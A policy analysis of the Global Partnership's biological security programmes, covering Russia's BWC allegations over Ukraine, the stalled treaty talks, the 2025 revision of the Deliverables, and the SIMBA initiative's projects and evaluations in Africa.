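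Peter Maurer, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the Security Council in July 2020 that aid had to reach everyone in need "without the threat of politicization or manipulation", and that need was the only reasonable basis for giving it. He was speaking about humanitarian aid in conflicts, not about the Global Partnership. But his principle is difficult for threat reduction programmes, which may choose a laboratory because of the pathogens it stores rather than the number of sick people nearby. Maurer did not want to separate health and security entirely, and called their convergence on the front lines a "simple and experienced truth".

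### Russia's allegations

Military funding for health laboratories also creates a political problem. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, for example, Russia alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work there. At Russia's request, the parties to the BWC held eight consultative meetings in Geneva that August and September, according to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022).

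Russia was not satisfied and took its complaint to the Security Council. Global Issues' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022) reports that the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzya, cited a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry as evidence of military biological activity. By his own description, however, the agreement was meant to prevent the spread of pathogens and knowledge that could be used to make weapons. This is ordinary threat reduction work, and British and German military bodies have carried out similar health projects in Africa. But a defence department paying for laboratories abroad can easily look suspicious to someone who has never heard of such programmes.

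The UN saw no sign of a weapons programme, but it had no agreed way to settle Russia's complaint. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the BWC gives no guidance on what kind of investigation the Council may begin. The Secretary-General's Mechanism did not suit the complaint either, because it investigates the alleged use of weapons and Russia had complained about their development.

Members replied in the Berlin declaration by condemning Russia's "malign disinformation activities" and promising "maximum transparency" about their projects. Baumann accused Russia of trying to justify its war. Members partly fulfilled the promise that December by submitting a list of projects to the BWC, but the list omitted values for recent US Defense Department projects, the only ones without them and the kind Russia was criticizing.

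The allegations later spread to Africa. *Mapping Russian Biological Disinformation Targeting African Audiences* (2026), a study by the Partnership's counter-disinformation initiative, examined more than 200 sources on eight African countries. It found the most activity around Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, and comparatively little in Mali and Libya, where Russian forces were already present. The initiative concluded that Russia uses such claims where it wants to gain influence. Eight countries are too few to establish this, and the size of each country's media market might explain part of the pattern. The study catalogued claims but did not measure how many people believed them.

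### Talks on the Biological Weapons Convention

In Berlin, members had called on the BWC's review conference to end the treaty's long stalemate. The conference, which closed on 16 December 2022, achieved much less. Germany, speaking for the Global Partnership (2022), said the outcome "cannot be called a breakthrough" but was the minimum needed to continue.

The conference set up a working group close to the expert group that members had wanted. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics, among them compliance and verification, scientific developments, and help for countries that come under attack. Members had also hoped for a permanent mechanism to review new science, but the conference agreed only on an intention to develop one.

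Three years later, the working group had still not finished. According to CBW Events, delegates at its December 2025 session ran out of time just after reaching page 21 of a 29-page draft report, having agreed on about half of the text. They scheduled another session for February 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* attributes the failure to adopt a final report in 2025 to procedural deadlock. That year's annual meeting of the treaty's parties also ended without agreement on substance. The pandemic had given members a strong argument for reforming the treaty, but they needed the other parties, including Russia, to agree.

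### The 2025 Deliverables

Members could change their own aims without Russia's consent. They revised the Deliverables in 2025, when Canada again held the presidency, as it had during the 2018 update. The current and earlier versions of the Global Partnership's biological security page differ as follows:

| Deliverable | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Secure dangerous materials | None |
| 2. Counter deliberate misuse | Adds "anticipate" and "investigate" |
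| 3. Respond to attacks | Adds "attribute" |
| 4. Strengthen the BWC and related rules | Adds counter-terrorism obligations |
| 5. Promote responsible conduct | Specifies conduct in biological science |

Ordinary health aid is least useful for two of the added tasks, "investigate" and "attribute". The change to the fifth aim largely restores a phrase members removed in 2018. Natural disease is still absent from all five aims, even though a natural or accidental outbreak had since killed millions of people.

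The page's only explanation is that members revised the Deliverables to keep them "fit for purpose", so it is unclear how much the pandemic influenced the new wording. The war in Ukraine and the work with INTERPOL could each have led members to make the same changes. Russia's campaign had a clearer effect on the working group for all types of weapons. The Global Partnership's *CBRN Security* page lists countering disinformation as one of the three aims the group adopted in 2025.

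Other details on the biological security page also changed. The earlier version described the Deliverables as consistent with the BWC and the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries prevent and control outbreaks. The later version mentions the BWC but not the Agenda. The "friend of the chair", an outside expert listed beside the working group's co-chairs, changed from Yenew Kebede of Africa CDC to Adrien Sivignon of INTERPOL, and the co-chair named on the page changed from Portugal to France. The page does not explain these changes, and it still describes the joint programme with African partners.

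## What did the joint programme in Africa build?

The Africa Signature Initiative (SIMBA), which members run with African partners, has mostly built rules, networks and expertise. By 2025, work under the initiative had produced a continental legal framework, five regional working groups and 315 certified specialists, but not the laboratory upgrades that Africa CDC had planned. Much of this grew out of a Canadian project that began in 2019, before both COVID-19 and the initiative.

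### From separate projects to a joint programme

Before the joint programme, each Global Partnership member chose its own projects in Africa. The Partnership's *Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)* gives two reasons for working jointly. The Ebola outbreaks of 2014–15 in West Africa and 2018–20 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and then COVID-19, had shown that disease could disrupt a whole society. Biological threats were also too varied for any one country to counter, so donors and African governments needed to work towards the same goals and avoid duplicating projects.

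The Global Partnership adds that similar collective efforts succeeded in other fields during its first decade. The comparison is generous, because biosecurity across a continent has no obvious end point. None of the three outbreaks was an attack, so they are better evidence of weak health systems than of a growing terrorist threat.

Africa CDC's *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention* reports that, in WHO assessments, almost three in four African countries had little or no capacity for biosafety and biosecurity. Africa CDC had begun a Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative in April 2019, according to *LabVoice Empowering Africa's Future* (2025), from its partner in the initiative, the African Society for Laboratory Medicine. Members therefore had an African plan to support, and the pandemic gave them a reason to support it together.

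They discussed the idea with African partners in November 2020 at an online conference run by Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy meetings. The Global Partnership reports that participants broadly agreed this was the right initiative, with "the right partners at the right time". Trevor Smith of Canada's threat reduction programme used the same words in a 2025 press release, so the phrase may be closer to a slogan than a record of what African participants thought.

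The Global Partnership and Africa CDC then formed an informal Dialogue Partnership, which gave the agency a recognised role in a group with no African members. Britain launched the initiative during its 2021 presidency. That November, Africa CDC, Britain, Canada and South African representatives held a week-long online conference for parliamentarians and other decision-makers, because lasting biosecurity requires laws and budgets that only they can approve.

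### Six principles and four pillars

The conference issued six principles. The Global Partnership's *Principles for Strengthening Biological Security in Africa* (2021) can be summarised as follows:

1. Adopt, enforce and pay for laws on biosafety, biosecurity and non-proliferation, using Africa CDC's legal framework as a guide.
2. Set up national bodies that promote responsible science, investigate outbreaks and prosecute misuse.
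3. Build laboratories that countries can sustain, with regional centres to train the engineers who maintain them, and fund Africa CDC's own work.
4. Develop early warning and surveillance, and share the information promptly.
5. Make biosecurity part of outbreak response, and consolidate or reduce stores of dangerous samples.
6. Cooperate across ministries and with African and international organisations.

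The second and fifth principles deal most clearly with security, and the fifth repeats the G8's 2002 call for states to hold fewer pathogens. The principles set no funding amounts or deadlines.

Members and Africa CDC organised the work into four pillars: biosafety and biosecurity, national frameworks, surveillance and epidemic intelligence, and non-proliferation. Each pillar has a working group with two chairs, one from the Global Partnership and one from Africa. The groups identify projects, but a member or another donor has to pay for them. Britain, for example, budgeted £25,000 for a year of work by a public health consultant who co-chaired the biosafety group. Members that want to contribute without running a project can give money to Canada, which passes it on and manages the project with the organisation doing the work.

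This arrangement gives African officials a say in what the groups propose, but donors decide what to fund. It has also become more formal. ASLM's *Africa Charts New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Tackle Cross-Border Threats* (2025) lists a SIMBA coordination unit with an address at the Robert Koch Institute, although the Global Partnership as a whole has no secretariat.

### The main projects

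| Pillar | Project | Funding | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety and biosecurity | Support for Africa CDC's biosafety and biosecurity work | Canada, C$5.8 million | 2019–2025 |
| Biosafety and biosecurity | Kenyan degree and related training | Canada, C$671,358 | 2022–2024, later renewed for two years |
| National frameworks | African Union legal framework | Part of Africa CDC's plan, which Canada and others funded | 2021–2025 |
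| Surveillance and epidemic intelligence | Health Security Partnership | Canada and Germany at the launch, Britain from 2025; value not stated | 2023–2028 |
| Non-proliferation | Bringing African states into the BWC | Canada, C$3 million | 2022–2026 |

The first project in the table is the only one that predates the initiative, and it has the most results. Canada helped fund Africa CDC's first five-year biosafety and biosecurity plan. Under that plan, 315 professionals completed the first level of a new certification programme and 45 began the second. Africa CDC also prepared about 20 trainers in each of 12 countries, using a course it had first written for COVID-19 and later broadened. These results cannot be credited to Canada alone, because the plan was also supported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Pentagon's threat reduction agency, the World Bank and the Nuclear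 Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation.

Other older work now appears under the initiative's name. The Global Partnership's *SIMBA Project Updates* (2026) lists a Finnish project with Tanzania's veterinary laboratories whose first phase began in 2014. Listing such projects fits the aim of aligning members' work, but it makes the initiative's own contribution look larger than it is.

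Masinde Muliro University of Science and Technology developed the new Kenyan degree with the International Federation of Biosafety Associations to train specialists locally. The Global Partnership calls it Africa's first undergraduate programme dedicated to biosafety. By April 2026, a federation official was teaching a third-year course there on biosafety in field laboratories. Whether graduates find suitable jobs will matter more than the launch, since Africa CDC's evaluators found that countries had struggled to fit newly trained people into their public services.

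#### National laws

African heads of state adopted the legal framework, a common text that countries can adapt into their own laws. Africa CDC's programme lead reported in slides from mid-2025 that seven countries had adapted it (Masuku, 2025). The evaluation describes much less progress. It found that seven countries had drawn up roadmaps and trained people to draft laws, and that some, such as Zimbabwe and Botswana, were in the early stages of adoption. The evaluation is probably the better guide because it is more specific and less flattering to the agency that commissioned it.

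#### Disease surveillance

The Health Security Partnership connects health and security officials so that countries can detect outbreaks of any origin sooner. The WHO, Africa CDC and the Robert Koch Institute run it. It started in 2023 in The Gambia, Mali, Morocco, Namibia, South Africa and Tunisia, and in May 2025 the partners announced that Rwanda would join for the second phase.

South Africa agreed a roadmap during the first phase, and in March 2026 the partners used it to adapt and deliver a course in Johannesburg on detecting and assessing outbreaks. All seven countries were represented at a review meeting the next month. Participants reported better surveillance, more genetic sequencing of pathogens and safer laboratory practices, according to Rwenji (2026), in *Partners Review Progress on Strengthening Disease Surveillance and Health Security Across Africa*. Rwenji gives no figures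 for how much sooner any country now detects an outbreak.

#### Joining the Biological Weapons Convention

The non-proliferation project has the clearest measure of success. Canada's description of it refers to eight African states outside the BWC, three of which have since joined. The first was almost certainly Namibia, which acceded on 25 February 2022 (VERTIC, 2022). South Sudan followed on 15 February 2023 (PGA, *South Sudan becomes the 185th State Party to the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2023), and Comoros on 14 February 2025.

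Namibia joined so early in the project's first year that the project probably had little to do with it. The project more plausibly influenced Comoros, whose National Assembly approved accession in July 2024, after a parliamentary visit in March 2023 and a regional workshop that June, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Report on universalization activities* (2024). But the United States had also lobbied Comoros, and the European Union credited a project of its own in EEAS's *Comoros and Kiribati* (2025), so it is impossible to say how much Canada's money contributed.

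Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea and Somalia are still not parties to the treaty. Chad had started the process of joining by late 2024, while the Support Unit expected no action from Egypt in the near future. The treaty reached 189 parties in May 2025, and Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, gave the same total in November 2026.

When the project began, many African countries that had joined the treaty were not yet doing what was expected of them as parties. In late 2022, only 29 of the 47 had named a national contact point, and only 22 had ever submitted confidence-building measures, the effectively voluntary declarations that parties use to show they have nothing to hide.

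#### Policing

INTERPOL ran the work aimed most directly at deliberate attacks. In 2023, it began a five-year programme for police and their partner agencies in ten countries, including Morocco, Nigeria and Tunisia, with money from Canada, Britain, France and the United States. Nigerian officials, for example, took courses on biological crime scenes and joint investigations by police and epidemiologists. By April 2026, INTERPOL had finished its training in Nigeria and Tunisia and was moving on to evaluation.

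### What the Cape Town meeting found missing

A month after the Berlin declaration, members and African partners met in Cape Town to turn their plans into projects. Wilton Park's *Operationalizing the Signature Initiative to Mitigate Deliberate Biological Threats in Africa* (2022) summarises three days of off-the-record talks. Its rapporteur wrote that "further statements and declarations are not required at this stage" and that the initiative now needed action, money and strong African leadership.

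By one estimate cited in the report, a surveillance network for the whole continent would cost US$3 billion to set up and about US$700 million a year to run. A year later, Global Partnership news listed a Canadian announcement of $14 million for the initiative. Even if Canada had spent all of it on surveillance, it would have covered less than 0.5% of the setup cost.

Participants also wanted laboratories that African countries could keep running themselves. In response, WOAH was preparing a "Grand Challenge", supported by Canada, to find laboratory designs that are cheaper to sustain. Surveillance systems also needed work. Only seven African countries had shown that they could combine data on human, animal and environmental health. Africa CDC's event reports did not cover plant diseases, although an attacker might target crops.

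The most surprising gap was that Africa CDC, the main African partner, had no baseline assessment of the risk of deliberate attacks when members launched their programme to reduce biological threats in Africa. Participants asked the Global Partnership to help Africa CDC make one before requesting more support for dealing with the risk. They also proposed mapping the sites that handle high-consequence pathogens, with attention to areas of conflict or terrorist activity. The work on laboratories and surveillance was still useful because it also helps against natural outbreaks, but without the assessment, donors had little basis for deciding which security projects were most urgent.

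Wilton Park had planned for participants to support a call by African ministers for a fund to strengthen Africa CDC's regional centres. The meeting report still listed finding donors and African leaders willing to commit a budget as a future task.

### Africa CDC's own assessment

Africa CDC's evaluation of its 2021–2025 plan is the best African evidence on what followed. Between April and June 2025, evaluators surveyed or interviewed 297 people from 53 of the African Union's 55 member states. The plan shares aims, donors and several projects with the initiative, but the two are not identical.

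The evaluators rated coordination and training most highly. Five regional working groups had held a total of 100 meetings, bringing together health, agriculture and security officials. Laboratories that received training wrote safety manuals and procedures, which some had never had before. One official said their country's own laboratories had detected two outbreaks of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, and credited the plan with the improvement.

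The programme made much less progress on buildings and equipment. Africa CDC had planned ten infrastructure upgrades and five rounds of equipment certification by 2025, but missed both targets because it had no money for them. This undermined some of the training, because a biosafety cabinet may not protect even staff who use it correctly if nobody checks it each year. One respondent said that many laboratories had to wait for donors to pay for these checks.

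Certification of institutions that handle dangerous pathogens was also slow, with four certified by 2025. Africa CDC was short of staff. It had wanted at least five people dedicated to the programme, but started with two and still had two at the end. Experts from member states filled some of the gaps, but the agency could offer countries little hands-on help.

The evaluation has similar weaknesses to the Canadian one. Almost two-thirds of the respondents worked for government bodies, public laboratories or health institutes, many of which took part in the plan, and Africa CDC reviewed the drafts. The praise for training rests largely on what respondents said about their own institutions. Their criticism is more convincing, because they had less reason to exaggerate failures, and the missed targets are easy to check.

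Some of the gaps have narrowed since Cape Town. In 2022 only one regional training centre was under development, in South Africa. By mid-2025 three were operating, and Africa CDC's partners planned to open two more, in Central and Northern Africa, in the second quarter of 2026.

### Can the work last?

Canada paid for at least part of every project in the table, so a change in Canadian policy could affect all four pillars at once. So far, Canada has kept paying: it renewed its support for the Kenyan degree, and the surveillance partnership has a second phase until 2028, with Britain as an additional donor.

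American support is less certain. In 2024 the United States told the BWC's Support Unit that it was giving the initiative "robust financial support". In June 2025, ASLM's *Central Africa Regional Consultative Meeting* (2025) listed Canada, Britain, CEPI and the World Bank as funders of the biosafety programme, but no American agency, although two had supported the 2021–2025 plan. The omission might reflect a loss of American money, but a short list of funders cannot establish that, and in April 2026 the Global Partnership still listed the Pentagon's threat reduction agency as a funder of INTERPOL's programme.

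The United States left the WHO in January 2026. The surveillance partnership is the project most exposed to the withdrawal, because the WHO helps run it, but its named funders in the second phase are Canada and Britain. It was still holding courses and meetings that spring, and neither Rwenji nor the Global Partnership's April update mentions any effect from the withdrawal. Cuts to WHO staff could still slow the work even if the donors stay the same.

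External health aid to Africa has fallen by nearly 70% since 2021, according to a statement carried by ReliefWeb, while disease outbreaks rose by more than 40% between 2022 and 2024. The fall in aid may look especially steep because the 2021 figure included emergency COVID-19 aid, but African governments will still have less outside money for laboratories.

Africa CDC has since presented a biosafety and biosecurity strategy for 2026–2030 (Ngailo, 2026, *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security*). While the agency was preparing it, one priority was to help countries move from foreign to domestic funding. A few officials told the evaluators that their national budgets now had a line for biosafety and biosecurity, but the evaluators found that this was still rare.
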